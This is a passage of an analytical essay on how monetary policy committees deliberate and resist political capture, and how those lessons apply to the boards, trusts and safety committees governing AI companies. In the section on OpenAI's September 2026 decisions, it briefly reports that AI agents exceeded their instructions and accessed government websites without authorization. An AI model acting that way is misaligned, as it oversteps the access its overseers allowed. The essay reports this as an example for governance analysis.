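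In Gai's view, these arrangements encouraged free riding and groupthink, so the board could reach a consensus without anyone testing the proposal. The RBA Review also wanted the bank's officials to face stronger challenge, and it recommended a separate monetary policy board with more economic expertise. The government set one up in March 2025. That July the new board voted 6–3 to leave its rate at 3.85% and published the vote count without saying who voted which way. The old board didn't publish votes, so outsiders can't tell whether its members disagreed less or just kept their disagreements private.

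A committee might try to encourage challenge by having junior members speak before the governor. Gai cites theoretical work by Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen, who found no best speaking order when members are equally expert. When some members are much more expert than others, letting juniors speak first can make decisions worse, because it gives the more expert members a reason to hide what they know.

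After a bad decision, a unanimous vote doesn't show whether nobody had doubts or several members kept theirs quiet. The committee needs different forecasts in the first case and safer ways to dissent in the second. Records of what members said before the vote would help distinguish the two, but members may speak differently if they expect others to read those records.

### What changed when FOMC members learned about the transcripts

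Staff had taped FOMC meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. Members believed that staff then erased the tapes and kept no other record, but the Fed had typed transcripts in its archives. Most members found out on a conference call on 15 October 1993, while Congressman Henry Gonzalez was pressing the Fed to be more open. Greenspan had warned Congress that publicity would turn the record into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to new ones.

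Researchers therefore have transcripts from before and after members learned that they weren't speaking privately. In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) compared the four years before the discovery with the four years after it, following the 19 members who were serving at the time. They counted each member's words, statements, questions and numbers, and used a program that identifies topics from words that tend to occur together.

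The analysis covers the two main parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members describe the state of the economy after weeks of preparation. In the second, the chair says what policy he favours and the others respond. Publicity could improve the first part by giving members a reason to prepare, since a badly informed speech will eventually embarrass them. It could harm the second, because a member who opposes the chair risks going on record as the only person who was wrong.

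A comparison of averages before and after 1993 can't settle the matter, because the economy also changed. The Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly as well, which may have removed short interruptions. Hansen and colleagues therefore tested whether newer members changed more than experienced ones. Outsiders know less about a newcomer's ability, so newcomers have more to gain or lose from what the transcripts reveal. For each measure of speech, the researchers estimated

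measure = member effect + meeting effect + a × experience + b × experience × after

where "after" is 1 once members knew about the transcripts and 0 before. The member effect allows for each person's usual way of speaking, and the meeting effect for whatever everyone was responding to that day. If b is negative, newer members increased that kind of speech more than experienced members did.

| | Average change after 1993 | Extra change for a newcomer |
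|---|---|---|
| Numbers quoted, economic discussion | +53% | +48% |
| Numbers quoted, policy discussion | +45% | +78% |
| Statements made, policy discussion | −16% | −34% |
| Questions asked, policy discussion | −29% | −52% |

The last column compares a newcomer with a colleague who had 20 more years at the Fed. Newcomers also raised a wider range of topics in the economic discussion, which is consistent with more preparation. In the policy discussion, they kept to fewer topics and gave their views in a few long statements.

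The 48% is weaker evidence of better preparation than it seems. When Hansen and colleagues repeated their analysis as if the discovery had happened in October 1990, the effect on newcomers' use of numbers in the economic discussion was about as large, although it was not statistically significant. Newcomers also spent more of their time on data-related topics after 1993, which is better evidence of preparation because the false date did not produce the same pattern.

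The evidence for conformity is also incomplete. It shows more clearly that newcomers stopped asking questions than that they stopped disagreeing. The researchers used the topics that members discussed to estimate how likely each was to voice disagreement with Greenspan's proposal. That likelihood fell by about three percentage points more for a newcomer than for a veteran, but the difference was not statistically significant when they used a hand-coded record of the disagreement that members had actually voiced.

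To weigh the gain against the loss, Hansen and colleagues measured how well the topics one member raised predicted what other members talked about later. By this measure, newcomers became more influential, and their influence on what Greenspan said at the next meeting rose by 2% to 12%, depending on how similarity was measured. The researchers conclude that the extra preparation mattered at least as much as the conformity. But a member can take up a topic without accepting the argument, and the researchers acknowledge that their finding doesn't show that interest rate decisions improved.

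The Bank of England has tried to get the benefit of publishing transcripts without the harm. Its committee members debate freely on one day and read out prepared statements on another. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the statements after eight years, but not transcripts of the debate.

### Protecting a reputation

Members may worry about how a decision will look even when their discussion stays private. In a 2007 model by Bauke Visser and Otto Swank, a committee of two decides whether to go ahead with a risky project. An able member always gets correct information about whether it will succeed, while a less able member's information is no better than a coin toss. Two able members always get the same information, so if the members' information conflicts, at least one is less able.

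Suppose a committee has two members, each with a 50% chance of being able, and it approves a project only when both have good news about it. If the committee approves the project, outsiders know that the members agreed and raise their estimate of each member's chance of being able from 50% to 60%. If it rejects the project, the members may have disagreed, and the estimate falls to about 45%. A committee with conflicting information should reject the project, but its members would look more able if they approved it.

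Renes and Visser (2024), in *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them*, tested this in a laboratory. Half of the participants formed two-member committees and the other half judged the members' ability. In some treatments, members earned more when the judges rated them highly. Some judges saw only the decision, while others also saw the members' statements about how confident they were.

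As the model predicts, the judges gave higher ratings to committees that went ahead. But members whose pay depended on the ratings were no more likely than the others to go ahead when their information conflicted. This doesn't prove that reputation is harmless, because Renes and Visser found signs that something about the laboratory had led even committees with no reputation to protect to make more bad decisions.

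Across the experiment, judges who received members' statements learned considerably more about the members' ability than judges who saw only decisions. In theory, judges should ignore the statements, because anyone can claim to be confident. But about half of the members let their statements depend on what they had learned, even when ratings affected the members' pay.

Renes and Visser contrast their work with an experiment by Sebastian Fehrler and Niall Hughes, who varied how much of the decision-making process outsiders could see. In that experiment, openness did harm decisions, because it stifled the exchange of information and made members unwilling to change their minds. The two results are compatible, because Renes and Visser's committees always shared their information in private. Together they give some support to the Bank of England's practice of publishing members' prepared reasons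 but not their debate.

### Disagreement that the vote leaves out

When members settle their differences before voting, the public may lose information about the economy as well as about the committee. Ortiz and Rodrigo (2026), in *Reading the Room with AI*, looked for this information in the FOMC's minutes, which come out three weeks after each meeting. They used an index of hidden dissent, which measures disagreement in the discussion from language associated with formal dissents. They tested whether adding the index to 123 published economic series improved forecasts of US growth over the following year.

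The forecasts covered the full range of possible growth rates, from a deep recession to a boom. Adding the index reduced the forecast error by 4.1% overall and by 5.6% in the middle of the range. The index was much less useful for judging the risk of a very bad year. It improved forecasts of fairly weak growth only after Ortiz and Rodrigo also accounted for financial conditions, and even then it did not improve forecasts of the worst 5% of outcomes.

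Growth tended to exceed what the public data implied when hidden disagreement was high, and to fall short of it when hidden disagreement was low. A committee that agrees about the outlook may therefore be too optimistic about growth. The FOMC's published growth forecasts and its stated view of the risks did not improve predictions of growth at all, which suggests that useful information disappears as members work towards a common position.

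The gain is modest, and it comes from one country and 70 overlapping forecasts. Ortiz and Rodrigo chose their two main tests in advance, which makes a lucky result less likely. But disagreement measured from the transcripts, which record what members said, did not improve the forecasts over the shorter period they cover. The staff who write the minutes may filter out unimportant disagreements, or chance may explain part of the result. Ortiz and Rodrigo also found that recorded disagreement halved after the 1993 reform, which fits the evidence that members became more guarded.

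### How fixed terms slow a takeover

Members also need to know that they will keep their jobs if they speak freely. The Federal Reserve's seven governors have staggered terms attached to their seats, and one term ends in January of every even-numbered year. A president who took office in January 2025 and filled seats only as terms ended would fill two in four years. The fourth seat, which would make a majority of the board, would come up in January 2032.

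Control of the FOMC would take longer. Five of its twelve votes belong to presidents of regional Federal Reserve banks, whom those banks' directors choose with the board's approval. A US president who could appoint only governors would need all seven for a majority, which would take thirteen years on this timetable. But governors often leave early, and most new ones join to finish someone else's term, so seats open up faster. A US president who controlled the board could also use its power of approval against regional presidents, who serve five-year terms.

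Overlapping terms may restrain members in another way. *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees* (Mihov and Sibert, 2002) models a committee with one new and one senior member, each serving for two periods. Hawks always vote for zero inflation, while doves want to raise output by surprising the public with inflation. Nobody knows which type a new member is. A new dove may vote like a hawk at first, because the public will then expect less inflation in the next period, and a lower rate will be enough to surprise it.

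When the two members disagree, they compromise on a fraction α of the inflation the dove wants. Mihov and Sibert choose α so that the dove is as well off as if a coin toss decided between the two votes. This gives 2α² − 4α + 1 = 0, so α is 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29. If the dove wants 4% inflation, the committee settles on about 1.2%. After a large shock, a new dove is more likely to stop pretending to be a hawk, so the committee still responds when responding is most valuable.

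All of this depends on the new member expecting to serve a second period. If a president can dismiss members at any time, a new member has more reason to please the president now than to build a reputation for later.

### Turkey's committee

Turkey had a monetary policy committee throughout the years when President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan was pressing for lower interest rates. In July 2019 he dismissed the governor, Murat Çetinkaya, before his term ended. The next governor, Murat Uysal, lasted sixteen months, until November 2020, and his successor, Naci Ağbal, lasted less than five, until 20 March 2021 (Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues, 2025, *(In)dependent Central Banks*). Ağbal's committee had raised the policy rate to 19% two days before he lost his job.

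Erdoğan then dismissed three other committee members, including two deputy governors, in October 2021. The committee cut its rate from 19% in September to 14% in December, although inflation was already around 20%. By October 2022 inflation had passed 85%. Higher world energy prices contributed to the rise, as did a falling currency, which the rate cuts had partly caused.

After winning re-election in 2023, Erdoğan accepted a different policy and appointed a new governor. The committee raised its rate from 8.5% in June 2023 to 50% by March 2024. Turkey's interest rates followed the president's wishes, regardless of how many people voted on them.

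### The disputes over the Federal Reserve

American presidents have also wanted lower rates, and have usually pressed the chair for them. Ioannidou and colleagues cite Thomas Drechsel's finding that 92% of presidents' meetings with Fed officials were with the chair. In 2018 Donald Trump repeatedly threatened to fire Jerome Powell, whom he had appointed. In 2025 the dispute spread to other members of the board.

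That August a governor, Adriana Kugler, resigned early, and Trump filled her seat with Stephen Miran, one of his White House advisers. Later that month Trump announced he was dismissing another governor, Lisa Cook, over allegations about her mortgage applications. Cook denied wrongdoing and sued. US law lets a president remove a governor only "for cause". The courts allowed her to stay while they considered the case, which reached the Supreme Court in January 2026. That month Powell disclosed that the Justice Department had opened a criminal investigation of him, and said the real reason was the Fed's refusal to set rates as the president wished.

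Trump got the chair he wanted when Kevin Warsh replaced Powell in 2026, but he did not get lower interest rates. In October 2026 the FOMC's rate was a quarter point higher than in January. Cook was still voting fourteen months after Trump announced her dismissal, and she dissented that October in favour of a rise.

The committee deserves only part of the credit for this. Inflation was high, and Warsh may have opposed a cut for his own reasons. A president can also influence members without removing them, since those who have seen a colleague face dismissal or prosecution may vote more carefully. Even so, Turkey's president could replace anyone who opposed him within days, while the American president had not removed one governor in more than a year.

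### What happens after a political change of governor?

Governments often change central bank governors for political reasons, though Turkey and the United States are extreme and unusual cases. Between 2000 and 2024, 28 economies changed governors a total of 132 times. Three economists who read the news coverage of these changes judged 50 of them to be politically motivated. The share was 48% in emerging markets and 13% in advanced economies. Governors who left in politically motivated changes had served an average of 3.4 years, compared with 6.1 years for the others.

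Interest rates tended to fall after political changes of governor, but not after routine ones. Inflation rose after the political changes, and growth picked up for a time. Forecasters also seemed to expect politically appointed governors to respond less strongly to inflation. When they raised their inflation forecast by one percentage point, they raised their policy rate forecast by about 0.7 points under a routinely appointed governor and 0.5 points under a political appointee. The estimates for inflation are uncertain, and a government that expects trouble may be more likely to replace its governor, so the change of governor may not have caused everything that followed.

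The effects were strongest when the new governor held unorthodox views, such as a willingness to help finance the government. But the economists classified governors' views using news reports from their whole time in office, so a governor with a bad inflation record may have been classified as unorthodox partly because of that record.

These results matter for committees because many of the 28 economies had one. If the other members had fully offset a new governor's influence, interest rates should not have changed much when the old governor left. But the governments may have replaced other members too, as Turkey's did, and the figures don't separate the effect of a new governor from the effect of other new members.

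### Does the protection come from numbers or from law?

Suppose a president wants control of a central bank, and nobody resigns early. The bank is run either by a single governor with a seven-year term or by a committee of seven members, with one member's term ending every two years.

| | President can dismiss at will | Law protects members' terms |
|---|---|---|
| Single governor | Immediately | Within seven years |
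| Committee of seven | Immediately | After six to eight years |

A committee of seven is much harder for a president to capture than a single governor, but only if the law protects its members from dismissal. Without that protection, the only added obstacle is the embarrassment of dismissing four people instead of one. Legal protection delays the president in both cases, but the delay is more reliable with a committee. A president may be able to replace a protected governor in the first month if the term happens to end then, but must wait at least six years to fill a fourth seat on the committee.

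Legal protection may not be enough to keep a central bank independent of politicians. Ioannidou and colleagues studied 317 appointments of governors in 57 countries from 1985 to 2020. They rated each appointee's independence from the government using biographies, press reports and a survey of 262 economists. Appointees did not become more independent after legal reforms meant to protect central banks from politicians. Where the central bank also gained the freedom to set monetary policy, reforms to protect the governor were followed by more political appointments. Ioannidou and colleagues suggest that politicians who lose direct control of interest rates try to regain it by choosing a friendly governor.

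Inflation was on average 0.46 percentage points lower under a governor who was one standard deviation more independent than another. The researchers acknowledge that high inflation may itself lead governments to make political appointments. Government bonds gained about 0.12% in the days around the announcement of a governor who was one standard deviation more independent, which gives some support to the idea that the choice of governor matters.

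Legal reform can still help. Jung, Romelli and Farvaque, in *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline*, examined 155 countries from 1972 to 2023 and found that reforms which increased independence improved monetary discipline and credibility. Both findings can be true, because a law may restrain a central bank's policy even if the government still chooses its friends to run it. Governments that pass such laws may also have already decided to bring inflation down.

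Protection from dismissal does not stop a president from appointing loyalists, but a committee can make this harder. The president has to find several loyal people instead of one, and some may prove less loyal than expected once their jobs are secure. It also helps if different people choose the members. In the United States, the directors of the regional banks choose some of them. But these advantages also depend on the law. If a president could treat any accusation as cause for dismissal, the Federal Reserve governors' fourteen-year terms would offer little more protection than Turkey's committee had.

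## What does this suggest for the bodies that direct AI?

The few companies that build the most capable AI systems also divide power between a leader and groups that can restrain the leader. Their boards face some of the problems that weakened Turkey's committee and Australia's old board. But they make different kinds of decisions from central banks, so the evidence from interest-rate decisions applies much better to some of their decisions than to others.

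### Who can stop a training run or a release?

A company's board oversees the chief executive and can dismiss him, so it has the legal power to stop a training run, in which the company builds or improves a model, or the release of a finished model. Whoever chooses the directors has final control, but can exercise it only slowly.

Under OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, a non-profit called the OpenAI Foundation has the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Nearly the same people sat on both boards at the time, so the Foundation provided little outside check. OpenAI also has a safety and security committee chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter. In September 2024 the company gave this committee the power to delay a release until safety concerns had been resolved, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman*. Sam Altman, the chief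 executive, left the committee at the same time.

Legal power over a chief executive can be hard to use. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and most of the staff threatened to leave. He returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

Anthropic, which first sold shares to the public in November 2026, has a more elaborate arrangement. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed to have five members with no financial stake in the company, can appoint four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders effectively control the other three seats, according to *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, an NPR report copied by HeadTopics.

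The Trust's majority is less secure than it appears from these numbers. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the Trust elects three directors directly but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee for the fourth. The founders will probably control that committee. If the Trust's three directors and the founders' three disagree about a release, the remaining director is the median voter. The Trust can refuse to nominate someone it distrusts for that seat, but this doesn't guarantee that it will win the vote.

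The trustees choose new members in consultation with the company, as Anthropic explained when former Fed chair Ben Bernanke joined. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which introduced the arrangement in 2023, trustees serve one-year terms, and the company expected the board rather than the Trust to make the most important decisions. The Trust can't directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to replace directors, who could then vote to dismiss him.

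The seven co-founders can also dissolve the Trust if they all agree and a majority of shareholder votes support it. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that founders and employees might combine to neutralize the Trust in a dispute over delaying a release. Suppose each co-founder has an 80% chance of agreeing to dissolve it. All seven would then agree only 21% of the time if they decided independently, but 80% of the time if they always thought alike. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* describes them as a close-knit group that has stayed united, so requiring all seven to agree probably protects the Trust less than it seems to.

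Meta is closest to having a single governor. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, holds a majority of the shareholder votes, so he can replace the whole board and vote down any policy that other shareholders propose.

In September 2026 the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. The accord commits each company to designate an independent committee of its board to oversee safety controls and ensure that the company fixes any problems, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

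| Body | Who chooses its members | Power to stop work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board | OpenAI Foundation | Can overrule or dismiss the chief executive |
| OpenAI's safety committee | OpenAI's directors | Can delay a release |
| Anthropic's board | The Trust and the founders | Can overrule or dismiss the chief executive |
| Anthropic's Trust | Existing trustees | None directly, but can replace some directors |
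| Meta's board | Zuckerberg, in effect | Can overrule him in law, but he can replace it |
| Committees under the accord | Each company's board | No explicit veto |

Politicians can also influence when companies release AI models, much as a politician set Britain's interest rate before 1997. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a paper by the advocacy group ARI, reports that in June 2026 the US government in effect limited the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6.

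### OpenAI's decisions in September 2026

In late September, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models. It had just disclosed that some of its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorization. On 28 September it said it was also delaying a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

*OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but the company had to weigh that against unauthorized behaviour. Beaumont attributes both decisions to the company and does not say that a board or committee made them.

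The safety committee may still have mattered. Fed chairs often win votes because they propose what their colleagues will accept, and an executive might delay a model's release because he expects the committee to object. Outsiders would see the same delay whether the committee had demanded it or played no part.

These decisions also do not show whether the committee could restrain a chief executive who wanted to go ahead, because Altman had already joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown. A more useful test would be a case in which Altman wanted to release a model and the committee objected.

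In the statement Beaumont quotes, OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, but it gave no number for this condition. If OpenAI resumes training in a month, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the safeguards have improved enough or the company has become more willing to take risks.

### How similar are these decisions to setting an interest rate?

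The student groups had a precise target, frequent feedback and a tool they could adjust in small steps. AI companies have these advantages for some decisions but not others.

| Condition | Setting a safety threshold | Approving a release | Containing an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed, measurable target | Usually absent | Possible once a threshold exists | Usually clear: stop the harm |
| Frequent decisions with feedback | Rare decisions, slow feedback | More frequent, but feedback is incomplete | Rare, though feedback may be fast |
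| Small, reversible steps | Thresholds can change | Possible with gradual access | A shutdown is often reversible, but the harm may not be |

Associated Press' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that experts think Anthropic has wide leeway in measuring whether it is meeting its stated goal of developing AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. A company that sets a safety threshold has to decide how much risk to accept in return for how much benefit. People can disagree about this without anyone making a mistake, so the laboratory results give little guidance, because they concern tasks with right answers. A group may still be preferable because more people accept its decision as legitimate.

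Once the company has a threshold, whether a model meets it is closer to a question of fact. For example, the rule might be that an agent may exceed its authorized scope in at most one test task in a thousand. Directors can still disagree about whether the tests are realistic, but they no longer have to agree on how much misbehaviour to tolerate. The finding that groups make fewer mistakes applies moderately well here, if members have the expertise to judge the tests.

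In Britain, the government sets the inflation target and the Bank of England's committee tries to meet it. If one group both sets the safety threshold for AI models and approves their release, it can lower the threshold when a model it wants to release fails. A similar split between two bodies would make that harder.

Feedback on releases is also incomplete. A committee that blocks a model never learns what would have happened if the company had released it. It learns more when it approves one, but even a long run of harmless releases is weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster. If twenty releases had independent and equal risks, and none caused a disaster, the 95% upper limit on the risk would still be about 14% per release, because twenty releases at that risk would have about a 5% chance of causing no disaster.

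More frequent releases would provide feedback sooner but leave less time to use it. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) cites a finding by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. If Anthropic's board keeps meeting as often as it did then, roughly twice as much development will take place between meetings.

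Small steps can make up for some of this uncertainty. A company can give a model to a few customers, watch how it behaves and then widen access. But if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model works, others can copy them, and the company can't recall every copy. The evidence from interest-rate decisions applies better to gradual access than to a release that can't be reversed.

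### Independent information, tenure and votes

The other three conditions depend more on the body making the decision than on the decision itself. Directors also need information from sources other than the executives whose plans they are judging. Under the accord, the board committee will receive reports from both the company's own teams and an external auditor or evaluator.

The second source may not be very independent. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. A company might therefore choose an auditor whose methods favour its models. Australia's experience suggests that directors also need enough expertise to question the information they receive. This lesson applies well to AI, because too little questioning is a problem whether officials are explaining an inflation forecast or safety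 test results.

Secure tenure matters just as much for AI as for interest rates. Turkey's committee shows that several votes offer little protection if one person can replace the voters. Zuckerberg could replace the members of a committee of Meta's directors in the same way. Anthropic's trustees don't depend on its chief executive for reappointment, but they serve one-year terms, while Fed governors serve fourteen. A trustee who wants to stay may avoid upsetting the colleagues who vote on re-election.

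Anthropic's co-founders have a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Once most co-founders have left and the share no longer exists, Anthropic plans to divide its board into three similarly sized groups serving three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. If one group faces election each year, opponents will normally need two elections to replace a majority, so directors will be better protected than they are now.

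The four commitments in the accord don't require the committees to publish how their members voted. Without such records, outsiders can't tell a committee that often challenges executives from one that always agrees with them. The Fed's transcripts suggest that publishing the whole debate could discourage questions, so the Bank of England's practice of publishing members' reasons but not their discussion may be a better model. The comparison with central banks is less certain here than for tenure, because directors may also worry about lawsuits or revealing weaknesses that attackers could use.

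### What happens if the members can't agree?

When a monetary policy committee can't agree on a change, the policy rate stays where it is. In an AI company run by a committee, the effect of disagreement depends on what happens by default. If a release needs the committee's approval, the model stays unreleased, but if a training run continues until the committee votes to stop it, the run goes on.

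Requiring broad support can make an AI company more cautious or less cautious, depending on what happens when a vote fails. If six of seven directors must agree, any two can block a release, but any two can also keep a training run going when the other five want to stop it. A company could reverse that default by authorizing each run only up to fixed points, so that it stops unless the directors vote to continue.

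The same choice arises on a very small committee. KSL reports that Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee with two members: Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Suppose a committee of two can block releases, and each member independently spots 80% of dangerous models but wrongly objects to 10% of safe ones.

| Rule | Dangerous models blocked | Safe models blocked |
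|---|---|---|
| Either member can block | 96% | 19% |
| Both must agree to block | 64% | 1% |

If 5% of models are dangerous, letting either member block a release prevents 1.6 additional dangerous releases per hundred models and delays about 17 additional safe ones. That is worthwhile if a dangerous release does at least eleven times as much harm as a needless delay, which is probably true for a model that might cause a disaster but may not be for a minor upgrade.

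Containing an incident within hours is a different problem. The student groups took no longer than individuals, measured in simulated quarters, but the experiment didn't test whether a board can meet in the middle of the night. The Fed's emergency instructions to its chair are a better guide. A company could let one person on duty shut down an agent at once and require a group's approval to restart it. A false alarm would then usually lose some hours of work, and restarting the agent, the more dangerous decision, would still get a second opinion.

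This arrangement won't suit every incident, because shutting down an agent that runs part of a hospital or a power grid could itself do harm. The company would need to decide in advance which systems the person on duty can stop alone, and to practise stopping them.

### When one mistake is very costly

A central bank can partly correct a bad interest rate at its next meeting, but the harm from a bad AI release may be irreversible. If so, the narrower spread of the student groups' scores matters more than their slightly higher average.

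Suppose a chief executive who decides alone makes a disastrous mistake in 5% of release decisions. Over twenty decisions, the chance of at least one disaster is about 64%. If five equally accurate people voted independently, their majority would be wrong about 0.12% of the time, and the chance of at least one disaster over twenty decisions would fall to about 2%.

Now suppose the chief executive chooses all five, and picks people who share most of his views about risk. They all make the same mistake in 4% of decisions, and individual mistakes bring each person's error rate to 5%. Voting can't remove the shared mistakes, so the chance of at least one disaster over twenty decisions is still about 56%.

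These percentages are invented, but they show why the appointment process can matter more than the number of members. A committee of five that one person selects may be only slightly safer than that person alone. The members of Anthropic's Trust are more likely to make different mistakes from one another, since they have worked in fields such as global health, law and economics. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that a physicist has joined them. But different backgrounds help less if all the trustees learn about a model from the same company briefing.

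### When every member consults the same AI model

AI advice can make committee members more accurate individually while making the committee less accurate. Suppose five members estimate how risky a release is, with independent errors of equal variance. They consult an AI model that is as accurate as one member and makes its own independent error. If each member gives the AI's estimate a weight of λ and his or her own a weight of 1 − λ, the variance of the committee's average is

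λ² + (1 − λ)²/5

where 1 is the variance of one person's unaided estimate. The first term doesn't shrink as the committee grows, because every member has copied the same error.

| Weight on the AI's estimate | Variance for one member | Variance for the committee |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| One-sixth | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| One-half | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| All | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If every member gives the AI half the weight, each member's error variance halves, so each has good reason to think the AI helps. But the committee's error variance rises from 0.20 to 0.30. The best weight for the AI is one-sixth, the same as it would have as a sixth member with one vote.

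A more accurate AI model should get more weight. Giving it half the weight improves the committee's average if its error variance is less than 60% of a member's. It is hard to know whether the AI's estimates are that accurate on a question such as the risk from a new kind of model, because there may be few past cases to check them against.

Members could consult different AI models, but these may make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would match only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

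This is good evidence that consulting several models is not like consulting several independent experts. It doesn't provide a correlation that can be used directly in the variance formula, because answers to test questions differ from estimates of risk. The models tested are also older than those of late 2026, so the amount of agreement may have changed.

Directors may depend on the same AI model without consulting it themselves. METR attributes much of the increase in Anthropic's speed to help from AI. If the staff use one model to design tests, analyse results and write the board's briefing, its errors could reach every director. The problem is worse when the company uses a model to help judge that model's successor, since both may miss the same problems.

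A committee can keep some independence by having members record their own estimates before they see the AI's. It can also ask a separate team to analyse the same evidence without using that model. Neither precaution helps if the underlying data are misleading.

### What can simulated FOMC meetings show?

Language models can also play the committee members. *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs* used seven agents, with two told to be hawks, two to be doves and three to be neutral. Each agent received economic figures, the last two rate decisions and a summary of business conditions that the Fed publishes two weeks before a meeting. If the agents still disagreed after the last round of debate, the most common prediction won.

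A simulation like this lets researchers repeat the same meeting with one feature changed, which nobody can do with the real FOMC. They can remove the debate or the hawks and see how the prediction changes. This is useful for finding effects that might be worth testing with people.

The simulation can't show whether a real committee would respond in the same way. The agents have no careers to protect, and their different views came from the researchers' instructions. If one model plays all seven members, they may still share its mistakes. The training data may also have included the actual decisions, which were widely reported. Meetings held after the models' training ended would provide a cleaner test.

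The choice of meetings also limits what the simulation can show about inertia. It used 15 rate rises, 15 cuts and 30 decisions with no change, and left out any meeting where the decision matched the one before or after it. The simulation therefore omits the long periods when the FOMC left its rate alone or kept moving it in one direction, which is when a slow committee would do the most harm.

The theory behind the simulation also makes the restrictive assumption that once an agent's stance is known, the economic data don't help predict its vote. But a real hawk can vote for a rate cut in a deep recession and still be a hawk. For AI companies, the simulation is more useful as a reminder to test how a group of agents reaches decisions than as evidence about how directors will behave.

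### Should AI have something like a central bank?

Some proposals would move part of the decision outside the companies. The one closest to a central bank is in *A Framework for Federal AI Policy* (Lumiere, 2026), a draft that calls for an independent US commission to certify the most advanced models. The commission would have seven members with fourteen-year terms, like the Federal Reserve's board, and would fund itself, as the Fed does.

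The evidence from central banks supports the commission's long terms more strongly than it supports having seven members. Staggered terms and legal protection for members would make it hard for a president to take over the commission quickly, but they wouldn't guarantee good decisions about AI models. The members would have no equivalent of the inflation rate for judging their own performance.

An article in Lawfare argues that the US government may be unable to provide the necessary independence, because without truly independent agencies, an AI supervisor will follow the party in power wherever the government puts it. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, as the main federal institution for the safety of advanced AI. An agency inside a government department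 would be more like Britain's arrangement before 1997 than like the Fed.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a board of independent technical experts to review AI models. Claims Journal (2026) reports that industry would fund the organization and the federal government would oversee it. Hassabis compared it to FINRA, the industry-funded body that regulates American stockbrokers. His plan could bring in expertise that a government agency would struggle to hire, but the industry funding is a concern.

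The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares AI companies that pay for their own evaluations to the banks and other firms that paid agencies to rate their debt before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to limit industry influence by having more public representatives than industry ones on its board. But the public representatives may develop conflicts of interest too, and the board can drift away from public priorities even though its official composition hasn't changed. When this happens, money is causing the members of a committee to make correlated errors.

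A Cato Institute (2026) article raises a different concern about a plan for a private standards body overseen by a federal agency. Experts would do the technical work and the government would have the final word, but the article warns that such a division may not last. When Congress set up a similar system for stock exchanges in 1934, the exchanges had considerable discretion and the regulator held powers in reserve.

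A group may also make it too easy for everyone to avoid blame. At Anthropic's stock market debut, Amodei promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems were safe. If it released a dangerous model anyway, he could point to the board's approval, the directors could point to the auditor's report, and the trustees could say they only appoint directors. New Zealand avoided this problem in 1989 by making one governor responsible for one goal.

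That solution is hard to copy for most decisions about AI, because the companies have no agreed measure of public benefit and some of their leaders are very hard to dismiss. Meta's directors couldn't keep Zuckerberg out for long against his will, because he can replace them. Putting one such person in charge would make it clear whom to blame, but wouldn't give anyone the power to act on that.

The case for one accountable person is strongest in an emergency. The goal is clearer, a few hours can matter, and investigators can later check when the person learned of the problem and how they responded. A company could decide in advance who can order a shutdown, and have the board review every shutdown and every time that person should have ordered one but didn't.
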